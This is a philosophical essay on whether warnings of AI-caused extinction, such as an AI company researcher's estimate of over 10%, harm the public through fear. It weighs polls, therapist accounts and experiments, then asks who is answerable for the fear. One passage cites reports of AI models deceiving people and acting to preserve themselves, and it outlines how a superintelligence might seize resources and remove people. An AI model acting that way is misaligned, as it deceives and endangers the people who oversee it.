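The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for POLITICO from 13 to 15 September, just after the warnings. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, but "moderate" covers a wide range of opinions. Someone who accepted Hubinger's estimate could reasonably choose it, and so could someone who put the chance at 2%.

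SmarterArticles concludes that in September "the belief rose on cue". The polls do not establish this, because POLITICO's 63% and Yahoo's 53% come from different questions. POLITICO's September figure falls to 37%, below Yahoo's, if people who saw a moderate risk are not counted as thinking extinction likely.

A headline can also report a belief as an emotion. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covers the POLITICO poll, whose published figures show how large people think the risk is. A person can think a risk is large without being terrified, as many smokers do.

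### Being concerned about it

Polls about concern seem to come closer to measuring fear, and some of them go back further. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might end the human race. In all, 46% were concerned, with 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people. By the end of 2024 the share concerned about AI had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs.

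It later rose again, but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals are now concerned, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives the figure has barely moved, from 45% to 44%. If alarming forecasts frightened everyone who heard them, conservatives should have become more concerned too. How people react probably depends partly on whom they trust, and by September 2026 the country's most prominent conservative was dismissing the danger. But YouGov's comparison covers three years, so much of the change among liberals may have come before anyone had heard of Coxon.

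"Concerned" is also ambiguous. A comment on the online forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* points out that YouGov's question could be about how likely people think extinction is or how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million could truthfully say they are very concerned about it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, has the highest figure, with 38% of Americans very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The same poll gives some evidence that the warnings changed opinion less than these figures suggest. The share who said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives was 53%, little changed from March.

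Other comparisons also show little sign of a sudden change in September. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. With about 1,300 people in each poll, chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference.

The Pew Research Center recorded a larger change, but over several years. Infobae (2026) reports that 52% of Americans told Pew in 2026 that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 37% in 2021. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026, according to CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026). SmarterArticles dates the 52% figure to mid-2026, so the September warnings cannot explain it. Because Pew's question compares concern with excitement, people may also move from "more excited" to "more concerned" by becoming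 less excited, without becoming more afraid.

### Being frightened

YouGov (2026) came closer to measuring fear in a survey of 1,099 American adults from 31 March to 2 April. The survey listed ten feelings about advances in AI and let people choose as many as they liked. While 47% chose "concerned", only 23% chose "scared", the same share as chose "hopeful", and 14% chose "overwhelmed". Fewer than half of the people who chose "concerned" could therefore also have chosen "scared".

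A poll that measures only concern may therefore count at least twice as many people as are frightened. Even the 23% may overstate distress, because it could include people who were only slightly afraid. Respondents were not asked what scared them, so they may have been afraid of losing their jobs. YouGov also ran the poll five months before the warnings.

The headline results of the September polls cover risk, concern and policy, but not how many people lost sleep, avoided the news or could not concentrate at work. Surveys about climate change and crime that lacked such details have also been a poor guide to how much people suffer.

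### What therapists report

Jenny and Justin Matthews, married therapists who treat anxiety, told CBS News that more of their clients were now anxious about AI. Justin Matthews described people who are no longer present with their friends and families because their minds are full of "what-if scenarios". If this happens often, it is a harm in Feinberg's sense and more than a passing hurt.

The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* relays similar accounts from other newspapers. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times that her clients' worries about AI had become a regular part of her workday and that she had "never seen an existential threat like this". People who already have an anxiety disorder may feel this distress more intensely. The sociologist Sherry Turkle compared the distress to depression about climate change, in which people feel that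 something is badly wrong but that nothing they do will help.

These accounts establish that some people are suffering, but not how many. Therapists see only people who have sought help, and a therapist in Silicon Valley sees an unusual number of people whose work depends on AI. Journalists writing about AI anxiety also look for therapists who have noticed it, so therapists who haven't are unlikely to be quoted.

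Even if more of a therapist's clients really do bring up AI after the warnings, they may be no more anxious than before. Suppose the number rises from two to eight out of 30. The six new ones may previously have worried just as much about war or their health. The therapist could check by comparing their anxiety scores from August and October. But that comparison wouldn't measure anxiety among people who never see a therapist, who may be calmer than her clients or unable to afford therapy.

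### Fear of what?

Much of this distress has little to do with extinction. Infobae, drawing on a report in The Washington Post, says the psychiatrist Tracy Foose felt "a form of existential terror" about AI when she discovered that companies could copy her face and voice so well that she might mistake the fake for herself. In the same article, Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford University's annual AI Index, says that most distress about AI concerns more immediate things. The most common is losing a job, which for many people also means losing a purpose. Justin Matthews also named uncertainty about jobs as a main reason for his clients' anxiety, and a student whom CBS News interviewed was worried mainly about privacy.

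In two surveys, more people worried about misinformation than about catastrophe. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* describes a poll of 51,993 people that YouGov ran for Anthropic in November and December 2025. In that poll, 64% worried about job losses, 56% about losing their ability to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. A rogue AI that destroys civilisation came last, at 27%. In another survey, YouGov found 84% of Americans concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, but only 41% concerned that a technology would end the human race.

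Those surveys came before the warnings, but people's priorities were similar afterwards. A Quinnipiac University poll in September found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, also found more worry about misuse than about AI acting by itself, although most worried about both.

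Fear about jobs was already growing. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would probably reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Catastrophe estimates therefore don't explain all the anxiety about AI that therapists or pollsters find. A worker who lies awake because her employer is replacing her department with software would do so even if no researcher had published a p(doom).

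The two fears can also be hard to separate in one person. An illustrator who has lost half her clients to image generators has a reason to take warnings about AI more seriously. Hubinger's estimate may then add to a fear she already had, in which case it caused only the increase.

### Do the warnings themselves raise anxiety?

An experiment can separate the effect of a message from other causes of worry. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read randomly assigned news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harms such as bias, or as beneficial.

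To test whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, researchers measured participants' concern about both catastrophic and immediate risks. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more.

This is good evidence that such messages affect what people say about AI, since random assignment rules out worried people choosing to read worrying headlines. But it is weak evidence that the messages hurt anyone, because both outcomes are judgements about risk, and a participant could report more concern without being distressed afterwards. Reading a few headlines in a survey also differs from hearing a named insider say that he earnestly believes AI could kill everyone.

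No experiment or long-running panel study published since September 2026 appears to have measured whether the warnings raised anxiety. The warnings may still have had an effect, because a month is little time to collect and publish results.

### Believing it and carrying on

It seems strange that half a country could think AI likely to destroy humanity and still carry on as normal. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) also found that 85% of people who had used AI chatbots thought them helpful. SmarterArticles describes a gap between people's stated beliefs and their behaviour. It notes that only about 300 people joined a march in London on 28 February 2026 that the organisers called the largest ever held specifically about AI safety.

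Some of this evidence is weak. The march took place six months before the warnings, so its size is not evidence of how people responded to them. SmarterArticles also mentions AI's absence from a list of Americans' worries that Gallup published in March, but AI was not one of the 16 subjects Gallup asked about.

The Argument's poll is more useful. In it, voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a political priority. Only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. About 2% of voters thought extinction was likely and ranked AI that highly, while 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. So about 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Because the published figures are rounded, even this small difference may not be real.

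One explanation is that many people had never thought about the question before the pollster asked it. A man who ticks "somewhat likely" after five seconds may not think about it again for months. He cannot suffer from a belief that never comes to mind, even if he would sincerely repeat it if asked.

People may also think of the danger as remote from their own lives. In YouGov's spring survey, 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society, but only 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reports a smaller gap from October 2025, when 48.6% of 2,519 American adults rated AI very or extremely risky for society and 34.7% said so for the average American. Extinction would kill the respondents too if it came in their lifetimes, but those who expect it "someday" may assume it will come later.

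Others may doubt the people giving the warnings. *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's report on the POLITICO poll, says that about half of Americans thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% called them a marketing strategy. Someone who thinks Anthropic is advertising the power of its products has less reason to fear them.

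But going to work is poor evidence that someone is calm. Most people would still have to pay the rent if they thought the chance of extinction was 10%, and they cannot protect themselves from it by moving house or having a scan. A father may drop his children at school, use a chatbot to write his reports and lie awake at night wondering whether the children will grow up. Neither his behaviour nor a poll that asks only about likelihood would reveal his fear. A higher estimate also does not necessarily mean more fear, since a woman who thinks the chance is 1% may be far more frightened than a neighbour who thinks it is 50%.

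### A study that could show harm

Polls taken only after the estimates were published cannot show how people would have felt without them. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-term data on public opinion about AI are rare, and that most surveys cover a single moment.

Researchers could run an experiment in which some participants read a news story that includes Hubinger's estimate, others read the same story without the number, and others read an unrelated story. They would measure anxiety and sleep before the reading, the next day and a month later. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the number added to the warning's effect. Further groups could read estimates of 1% or 50%, to test whether the size of the probability matters or only that it is above zero.

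The study would have to be large. Suppose 10% of the people who read the unrelated story have serious anxiety a month later, compared with 12% of those who read the estimate. The researchers would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would also have to consider whether it is right to frighten people for research, though they could limit the harm by using a story that most participants had probably already seen.

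But if most participants have already heard the warning, the experiment measures only the effect of hearing it again. Someone who was badly frightened on 9 September may not react at all in November, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the estimate was harmless.

A panel study already under way in August would avoid this. Researchers who had been asking the same people about their mental health every week could compare those who heard the warnings with those who did not. Suppose that serious anxiety rose from 10% to 12% among people who followed the news, and from 10% to 11% among those who did not. The extra rise among people who followed the news would be one percentage point. If 690 of every 1,000 adults followed it, in line with the Reuters/Ipsos figure, the warnings would have made about seven of them seriously anxious. If each of the seven spent ten extra days in fear, the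 total would be 70 fear-days per 1,000 adults.

This calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful, because people who follow the news about AI also hear about layoffs, wars and elections. A researcher also could not use the panel to separate the effect of Hubinger's number from the effects of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, because all three came within five days. The researcher would need the experiment to isolate the estimate's effect and the panel to find out what happened outside the laboratory.

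An average score could hide those seven people, as one hid the distressed mothers near Three Mile Island. The researchers should therefore decide beforehand to report separately on people with a history of anxiety, young adults, parents of small children and people who work with AI. They should also look for participants whose anxiety fell, since some people who had been quietly afraid for years may have been relieved that others were finally taking the danger seriously.

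## Who is answerable for fear of AI catastrophe?

Even if researchers found that the warnings of September 2026 had made seven in every 1,000 adults seriously anxious, they would not know who was answerable, meaning who owed those people a justification, an apology or some kind of repair. Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10%, could say he had only described a danger that AI companies are creating, but he works for one of those companies.

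### Creating a danger and reporting it

The company with the leaking plant both created the danger and wrote the letter about it, but different people could have done each. If a local journalist had discovered the leak and published the story first, the journalist would only have warned people about a danger the company created. An engineer at the plant who published the story would have both warned people and had some part in creating the danger.

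AI has people in all three positions. If highly capable AI systems are dangerous, a company that builds them without knowing how to control them creates a danger. An academic who has never worked on such systems but publishes an estimate of the chance of catastrophe only warns of the danger. Dario Amodei does both. He runs Anthropic, and according to the British magazine New Humanist, he thinks there is a 10% to 25% chance that AI will go disastrously wrong for civilisation.

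Many people are somewhere in between. Hubinger's team tries to make Anthropic's systems safer, and he presumably has less say than Amodei over how fast the company builds them. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, but the technology rests partly on his Nobel prize-winning research.

When a warning is true, whoever created the danger should normally answer for the fear. Suppose a journalist correctly reports that a company has endangered its neighbours by failing to maintain its valves. The company could have prevented both the danger and the fear by maintaining them, whereas the journalist could have prevented only the fear, by hiding something the neighbours had good reason to want to know. If people had to compensate others for the distress caused by true warnings, few would give them.

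The company might object that it did not choose the journalist's words, which is a fair point if he exaggerated. Suppose an accurate story would have made each of the 1,000 neighbours afraid for five days, but the journalist reported the risk as 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, and each was afraid for twelve. The company should then answer for 5,000 fear-days and the journalist for 7,000. If there had been no leak, the journalist should answer for all 12,000.

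However, if fear responds as weakly to probability as the experiments with electric shocks suggest, his false figure might have added only one day of fear per person. He would then be answerable for 1,000 fear-days, although he had overstated the risk a hundredfold. He would still deserve criticism for carelessness or dishonesty, however many people he frightened.

Dividing responsibility this way is harder for AI because nobody knows the accurate figure. The neighbours can compare the journalist's number with the company's measurements, but no measurement can show whether a 10% chance of AI catastrophe is too high an estimate. We have to judge a warner's conduct mainly by how she reached and presented her estimate.

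Someone who both builds AI and warns of catastrophe cannot blame others for either the fear or the danger. But if a company had to pay whenever its employees alarmed the public, it would have a strong reason to silence them. It would be better to base what the company owes on the danger it creates, because then it would save nothing by silencing them.

### Threats and warnings

When the people in control of a danger describe it, they can sound as if they are making a threat. Nozick discussed the difference between threats and warnings in a 1969 essay on coercion. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on that essay, gives the example of a man who shouts at a woman, "One more step, and you are dead!" He is threatening to shoot her, but she stops because she thinks he is warning her about a loose rock overhead.

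On Nozick's account, a speaker makes a threat if he would bring about the bad consequence partly to make disobedience worse for the hearer. If he would have other reasons, or if the consequence would happen anyway, he is giving a warning. Suppose an employer tells his workers that the firm will close if they vote for a union. This is a threat if he would prefer to stay in business and has committed himself to closing only to influence the vote, but a warning if he would prefer to close and simply wants them to know.

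An employer who would close anyway, but says so to sway the vote, is harder to classify. Nozick compares him to a teacher who tells a lazy student he is going to fail. The teacher wants to frighten the student into working, but she would fail him only because his work was bad. Nozick therefore counts this as a warning. Critics may object that the line between a warning and a threat is unstable if the speaker's whole purpose is to change what the hearer does.

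By this test, catastrophe estimates are not threats, even when researchers publish them to influence governments. No developer proposes to wipe out humanity to punish a parliament for failing to regulate AI. A company would be making a threat if it said it would release an unsafe system unless it received a subsidy.

But a developer's warning also differs from a bystander's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* contrasts threats meant to make someone act with statements such as "If it rains tomorrow, I'll kill you", which are not meant to make the hearer do anything. Nozick's stranger who may break a man's arm within the month also demands nothing, but he causes a month of fear. A company that says its future systems might kill everyone but keeps building them is more like this stranger than like a passer-by who points at a loose rock. Although the stranger may well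 intend the injury and the company hopes to avoid it, either could end the fear by giving up their plans.

### What makes a warning defensible

Someone who warns of a danger needs evidence of the danger itself, not just evidence that people believe in it. Jacob Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" their work could kill everyone before the decade ends. Coxon used to work at two leading AI companies, so he is a good source on what his former colleagues believe. But sincere people can be wrong, and Hubinger's public agreement mostly confirms that he is sincere.

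The reasons behind an estimate of AI catastrophe are more useful to the public than the number alone, because people can examine them. New Humanist describes two common ones. An artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, might have goals that conflict with ours. Whatever its goals, it would also have reason to gather resources and remove obstacles, and people could be both. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, points to early signs that existing models can deceive people and act to preserve themselves. A sceptic can ask how strong those signs are, but can do little with an unexplained estimate of 10% except agree or disagree.

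The warner should also say how uncertain she is and what her estimate covers. New Humanist cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts gave a median estimate of 5% that superintelligence, if anyone achieved it, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Hinton's estimate of 10% within 30 years was for extinction alone, without strong regulation. Someone who accepted the 5% but thought there was only a 60% chance of anyone building superintelligence would put the overall risk at 3%, which would still include futures in which people survived but lost control. A reader who saw only "experts say 5%" would not know what the number covered or what it was conditional on. Warners do not write the headlines, but they can state the conditions in the same sentence as the number.

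It also helps if people can act on the warning. A patient who may have caught an infection can take a test, but people can't test for AI catastrophe or move away from it. Most can only vote, write to a politician or join a campaign, and none of them is likely to make a noticeable difference alone. Bengio nevertheless told New Humanist that public awareness is "one of the most important factors" in managing the danger. If he is right, a warning may help the public as a whole while bringing almost everyone who hears it only worry.

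A rough calculation seems to favour warning people anyway. Suppose a warning gives a million people ten days of fear each. If a day of fear is valued at $10 and a life at $10 million, that fear is as bad as ten deaths. If the warning reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 expected lives out of eight billion.

But nobody knows whether a given warning reduces the danger. The same calculation would also excuse a lie if it worked. Warnings are meant partly to let people judge the danger for themselves, and someone who invents a number takes that chance away from them.

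### How should people hear bad news?

Even an accurate and useful warning can be given badly. Two English health authorities learned that a doctor who had treated their patients had HIV, and told the patients by letter. Some patients sued, arguing that the authorities should have told them in person.

The patients initially won in January 1995, when a judge in Manchester held the authorities liable to any patient who could prove damage. He thought the authorities were not to blame, because the Department of Health had steered them towards using letters. In *Appeal*, a memo to colleagues in the department, Turnbull (1995) warned that the decision could lead to claims whenever the health service sent worrying news by post. She also reported that the judge had not let the authorities present evidence that other methods would have been impractical.

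The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in November 1996. Medical Law Reports' *AB and Ors v Tameside & Glossop HA* (1997) describes the news as accurate but distressing, so the dispute was only about how the authorities had delivered it. In *A B and others v Tameside and Glossop Health Authority*, the court held that once the authorities had decided to tell their patients, they had to take reasonable steps in doing so and consider the foreseeable risk that the news would cause some patients psychiatric injury. They had met that standard, even though some patients had suffered distress.

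This seems a sensible standard, because every method has drawbacks. A nurse who breaks the news in person can answer questions and notice who is taking it badly. But ten nurses who each saw ten patients a day would need ten working days to tell 1,000 people, and many patients would hear rumours first. Letters can reach everyone on the same morning, and patients can call a number at the bottom for some of the help a nurse would give.

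The court did not have to decide whether the authorities should have told the patients at all. In 2001 the government stopped requiring the health service to notify every patient whose procedure had carried some risk of exposure to an infected worker's blood. According to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, it did so because the risk of transmission was low and notification made large numbers of people anxious. From then on, whether to notify patients would depend on the level of risk.

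Suppose each letter causes five days of fear, a harm valued at $50 in total. If one patient in 1,000 has caught the virus, the health service causes $50,000 of harm through fear for each infection it finds. If only one in a million has caught it, that harm rises to $50 million. An early diagnosis is very valuable to an infected patient, but below some level of risk it doesn't justify frightening so many others.

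An AI researcher who believes that the chance of extinction is 10% cannot use this argument for silence, because 10% is not a low risk. The patients' exposure was also over, whereas companies are still deciding what to build. But the duty to be careful in how one tells people does apply. Hubinger wrote on X, where he could not know who would read his words or in what state. He could not have visited his readers, but he could reasonably be expected to state his reasons and the limits of his estimate where a frightened reader would find them, and so could the journalists who repeated the estimate.

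### True information that hurts

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to catalogue the ways in which knowing the truth can do harm. He defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, so an invented catastrophe estimate is misinformation rather than an information hazard.

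Bostrom calls the risk that information will make its receiver sad or disappointed a psychological reaction hazard. His example is a dying mother whose only son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter reporting his death arrives quickly, she will spend her last days in despair, but if the post is slow, she will die in peace. As with the leak, the bad event and the news of it are separate misfortunes. Bostrom does not conclude that she is better off not knowing, because on some theories a person's life goes worse if she is ignorant of what matters most to her.

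Unlike the mother, people who hear about AI catastrophe fear an event that has not happened and that somebody may still be able to prevent. The mother is more like a man with a month to live who learns that AI might kill everyone within ten years. The news gives him little except worry about his grandchildren.

Bostrom's catalogue also includes evocation hazards, in which a vivid description can stir up feelings that a dry account of the same facts would not. On 9 September, Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the interviewer replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Viewers heard the number and also saw someone react to it with alarm.

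A number can also mislead people who have no other information. In one experiment Bostrom cites, people watched a wheel of fortune spin before guessing how many African countries there were, and those who saw a higher number guessed higher. A published estimate of 10% might similarly pull people's own estimates towards it, even if it has no sound basis.

Warnings can increase the danger. Bostrom notes that drawing attention to a powerful possibility may encourage people to pursue it. A government that hears AI could become powerful enough to destroy humanity may decide to regulate it or to build it first. Bostrom accepts that studying threats to human existence could do more harm than good, though he hopes it does not.

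Bostrom says the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore the hazard, because ignorance has dangers of its own, so these harms do not make a general case for silence. He adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that the remedy for partial information may be to provide more. He does not try to measure how common these harms are or weigh them against the benefits, so his catalogue cannot show that a particular catastrophe estimate should have stayed private. It does suggest that anyone who publishes an estimate should explain where it came from and who disagrees.

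### The charge of fearmongering

Some critics think the AI industry spreads this fear for its own benefit. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 article for Prospect magazine, the science writer Philip Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry. He argues that technology companies have promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond most people's understanding. In this myth, AI is dangerous because such clever people made it. He complains that journalists barely questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that the people making the technology must know best.

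Ball thinks the companies now seem to believe their own myth, and he does not say that the warners are lying. His charge is closer to carelessness than to fraud, so evidence that Hubinger is sincere does not rebut it.

New Humanist describes a more obviously self-serving pattern, in which the leaders of AI companies seem to believe that their own superintelligence will save humanity and their rivals' will destroy it. Elon Musk warned in 2016 that Google DeepMind might create an AI dictatorship, but now says his own company can be trusted to develop superintelligence. Such warnings also advertise the company of the person making them. Other critics say that talk of doom distracts people from job losses and environmental damage, although the experiments with news headlines found no such effect.

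A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. People who play down the danger can have motives too. Peter Thiel, who has invested in several AI companies, warned early on that fear would lead to harmful overregulation of AI. The profit motive is also a poor explanation for the claims of Coxon and Hinton, who both left jobs in the industry.

Ball and Coxon agree that the industry is largely responsible for the fear, even though they disagree about the danger. If Coxon is right, the companies are answerable for creating the danger, and if Ball is right, for spreading a frightening story without good grounds. The companies have a better excuse if the danger turns out to be unreal but their staff estimated it carefully and reasonably on the evidence at the time. The distress would then be nobody's fault, as when an unforeseeable earthquake causes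 a leak.

A false alarm could do much more harm than lost sleep. New Humanist points out that frightened democracies have adopted emergency powers and suspended freedoms, and that people have regretted it once the fear faded. Someone who calls for drastic measures based on an estimate of the risk of catastrophe should therefore have better evidence than someone who only asks people to pay attention.

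People who warn of AI catastrophe can reply that silence would leave others in danger and unable to object. Someone who has never heard of a risk cannot refuse to work on it, vote against it or demand that a company explain itself. Bengio adds that people had decades to respond to climate change and may not have as long with AI.

This is a good answer to anyone who would prefer the warners to say nothing, but a weaker one to Ball, who wants people to question the story, not to stop discussing it. It also sounds less convincing from a company that is still building AI. Receiving a letter about the risk would not have meant that the leaking plant's neighbours consented to it, and a public that has heard the warnings about AI still has no way to refuse the risk.

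### Nozick's argument applied to AI

Nozick argued that fear can justify forbidding an act even if its victims would be fully compensated, but only if the act crosses somebody's boundary. Killing people without their consent does, so developing AI could qualify if it might really kill people. Fear of losing a job to software does not qualify, because a company that offers an employer a cheaper alternative violates nobody's rights. Nozick's argument therefore doesn't cover much of the anxiety that therapists report, however painful it is. Misuse is more complicated, because if a terrorist used an AI model to make a weapon, the terrorist would cross the victims' boundaries and the developer would be involved less directly.

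Nozick had to explain why anyone would fear a broken arm that somebody would pay for. Fear of extinction needs no such explanation, because nobody would be left to pay or to collect. People could not sell the right to compensation for their deaths in advance either, since the buyer would die too. A rule of paying only those harmed therefore fails even before fear is considered. People also have a separate complaint about the fear they live with in the years when no catastrophe happens.

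If one in ten of the world's eight billion people spent ten days a year afraid of an AI catastrophe, compensating them at $10 a day would cost $80 billion a year. Several of the world's largest companies could perhaps pay that together. Deciding whom to pay would be harder, because anyone could claim to be afraid.

The sum would also provide only full compensation. Market compensation would require developers to bargain with everyone beforehand, and some people would not accept a chance of extinction at any price. If one refusal were enough to stop the work, no AI company could continue, but the same rule would also prevent anyone from driving a car. If refusals did not count, developers would be deciding for other people what their safety was worth, which was Nozick's objection to the rich man who paid the whole town.

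The fear is also difficult to trace to any one company. Suppose five developers each create an independent 2% chance of extinction. The combined chance is about 9.6%, and it would fall to about 7.8% if one of them stopped. That would prevent almost 150 million expected deaths, but the public might be nearly as frightened as before. Each developer could say, like the owners of Nozick's 50 plants, that people would be just as afraid without it. This is a reason to assess each developer by the danger it creates rather than by the fear that would remain if it stopped.

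Developers also affect one another more than the plants did. If one company were gone and the other four sped up to take its customers, the danger might not fall. A developer who says that others would build the technology anyway may be right, but if all five can say it, the sensible response is to limit all five. Fear is also a poor guide to which company is most dangerous. Coxon named Anthropic and OpenAI because he had worked there, and a company whose employees never speak in public might be taking greater risks.

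Nozick's argument is weaker if the danger is in doubt, and experts disagree widely about it. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher then at Meta, thought AI wiping out humanity was less likely than an asteroid strike, according to New Humanist. The public's fear is real despite this disagreement, and uncertainty may make it worse. But if AI posed no danger, its developers would be in the same position as the novelist whose book frightens the suburbs, and fear alone would be no reason to stop them.

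The argument therefore depends on there being some real danger, but not on Hinton's or Hubinger's figure. A 0.1% chance over ten years, or about 1 in 10,000 a year, would mean eight million expected deaths. Someone who thought the chance was one in a billion would expect only eight deaths, and could reasonably see no case for a ban. LeCun's view may be closer to one in a billion, so his disagreement with Hinton matters much more to what governments should do than a disagreement over whether the chance is 5% or 10%.

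Jared Warren's objection to coercing people over a danger of unknown size applies here, but he was writing about private protection agencies. A government can hold hearings, require companies to disclose their evidence and reverse its decision later. While experts disagree this much, the argument from fear is a better argument for requiring developers to show that their systems are safe than for banning their work outright.

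### Compensation other than money

Developers might offer people a share in what AI produces. Supporters hope that superintelligence will cure diseases, extend lives and speed the move to clean energy, and Bostrom called it "the big unlock" when speaking to New Humanist. A patient with incurable cancer might gladly accept a small chance of catastrophe for a better chance of treatment, but a healthy twenty-year-old might not, and neither would gain anything if the benefits never came. Charles Fried's idea that people compensate one another by accepting each other's risks does not help much either, because most people impose no comparable risk on the developers.

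People could also have some control over the danger. An elected government with the power to halt a project would at least partly answer the complaint that nobody asked them. This might not calm them, since the evidence that a sense of control reduced distress near Three Mile Island was weak. Regular reports from independent inspectors would help people judge whether their fear was still reasonable, but would also include any bad news the inspectors found.

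Another possibility is to pay for the treatment of people whose fear has become disabling. If seven in every 1,000 adults were affected (an invented figure), a country with 200 million adults would have 1.4 million such people, and $1,000 worth of therapy for each would cost $1.4 billion. The money would go to those who suffer most, and clinics could check who needed it. But therapy can only relieve the fear. If the danger is real, developers and the governments that regulate them are responsible for reducing it.

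## Can people be blamed for reacting with fear?

A developer that paid for frightened people's therapy might still object that they should not have been so frightened. That could mean that the danger is smaller than they think, that worrying does them no good, or that they are at fault for worrying. Any of these can be true without the others. A man waiting for biopsy results may have good reason to be afraid, gain nothing by lying awake, and deserve no blame for doing so.

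### Fitting fear and useful fear

Fear is fitting if its object is as dangerous as the fear represents it to be. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have long tried to separate fittingness from the other ways an emotion can be good or bad. In an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, D'Arms imagines someone who has to clean a disfiguring wound on a young soldier. It would be better, for the soldier's sake, not to feel disgust, but the wound would still be disgusting. D'Arms and Jacobson use the term "moralistic fallacy" for inferring whether an emotion is fitting from whether it would be morally good or bad to feel it.

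People can easily make the same mistake about AI, using the effects of fear to judge whether it is warranted. If fear of extinction is keeping children awake, that is a reason to comfort them, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. Fear that leads voters to support a sensible law may still be out of proportion to the danger.

In *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, Fritz uses D'Arms and Jacobson's distinction between an emotion's shape and its size. The woman's terror of a grass snake has the wrong shape, because the snake is not dangerous at all. If a neighbour of the leaking plant reacts to a 1 in 1,000 chance of illness as if she were certain to die, her fear has the right shape but the wrong size.

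People can only go by their evidence, which may mislead them. On a common view that Blatter, in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, examines, an emotion is warranted when the person is justified in thinking that it fits. The people of Hawaii who read the false missile alert had a warranted fear that did not fit, since there was no missile. (Fritz uses "fitting" for an emotion that suits the person's evidence, so he would call their fear fitting.)

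Fritz calls an emotion prudent if it promotes the person's own well-being. In one of his cases, someone you love has just had an operation that is equally likely to have left her healthy or permanently harmed, and you cannot learn the result for five minutes. Anxiety is fitting, but it achieves nothing. It is more useful to someone who goes home to check the stove, or who can't prevent a stock market crash but can spread her investments.

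Fritz thinks that anxiety is rarely useful, because people constantly hear of terrible possibilities that they can do nothing about. He also considers whether fitting emotions might be good for us in themselves, as true beliefs might be. Suppose you are sad after reading a book about historical atrocities, and you know how to take your mind off it. If you did, you would be happier and would still remember what happened, so it is hard to believe that you would be better off staying sad.

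A man who reads Evan Hubinger's estimate may benefit from an evening of anxiety if it makes him look up the arguments and write to a politician. He is unlikely to benefit from another six months of anxiety, even if the estimate is correct.

### How much fear does a 10% chance deserve?

In Fritz's Terrible Lottery case, somebody has put your name on one of 1,000 slips of paper. If that slip is drawn, you lose your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Fritz thinks some anxiety is plainly fitting here. Human extinction would be far worse, so some anxiety must also fit the same 0.1% chance of extinction.

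It is less clear how much more fear a 10% chance merits than a 0.1% chance. We can reasonably ask only that a person fear the larger chance more. If her fear had to be proportional to expected harm, she would need to fear the 10% chance a hundred times as much, because it means 800 million expected deaths instead of eight million. Nobody can feel fear over such a range, and a person who scaled her fear to 800 million deaths would have to be almost indifferent to a fire in her own kitchen.

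Ordinary dangers give a rough guide to how much fear a risk of extinction warrants. A 0.1% chance over ten years is close to the average American's chance of dying on the road in that time, which most people live with without much distress. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1 in 100 a year, and few people would get into a car if driving were that dangerous. If someone were considering only her own death, mild unease about the first risk and strong fear of the second would be about proportionate. But extinction would also kill her children and everyone else, so even the lower risk warrants more fear than driving does.

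D'Arms doubts that the facts alone can settle which risks merit fear. You can choke on a cherry, but eating cherries isn't dangerous, because a danger has to be likely enough and bad enough to merit fear. He imagines a rational alien without emotions who understands harms and probabilities perfectly but can't see why people call some risks dangerous and not others. Two parents may agree about how often heading a football causes concussion and still disagree about whether it is dangerous for children. D'Arms thinks they disagree about whether to be afraid.

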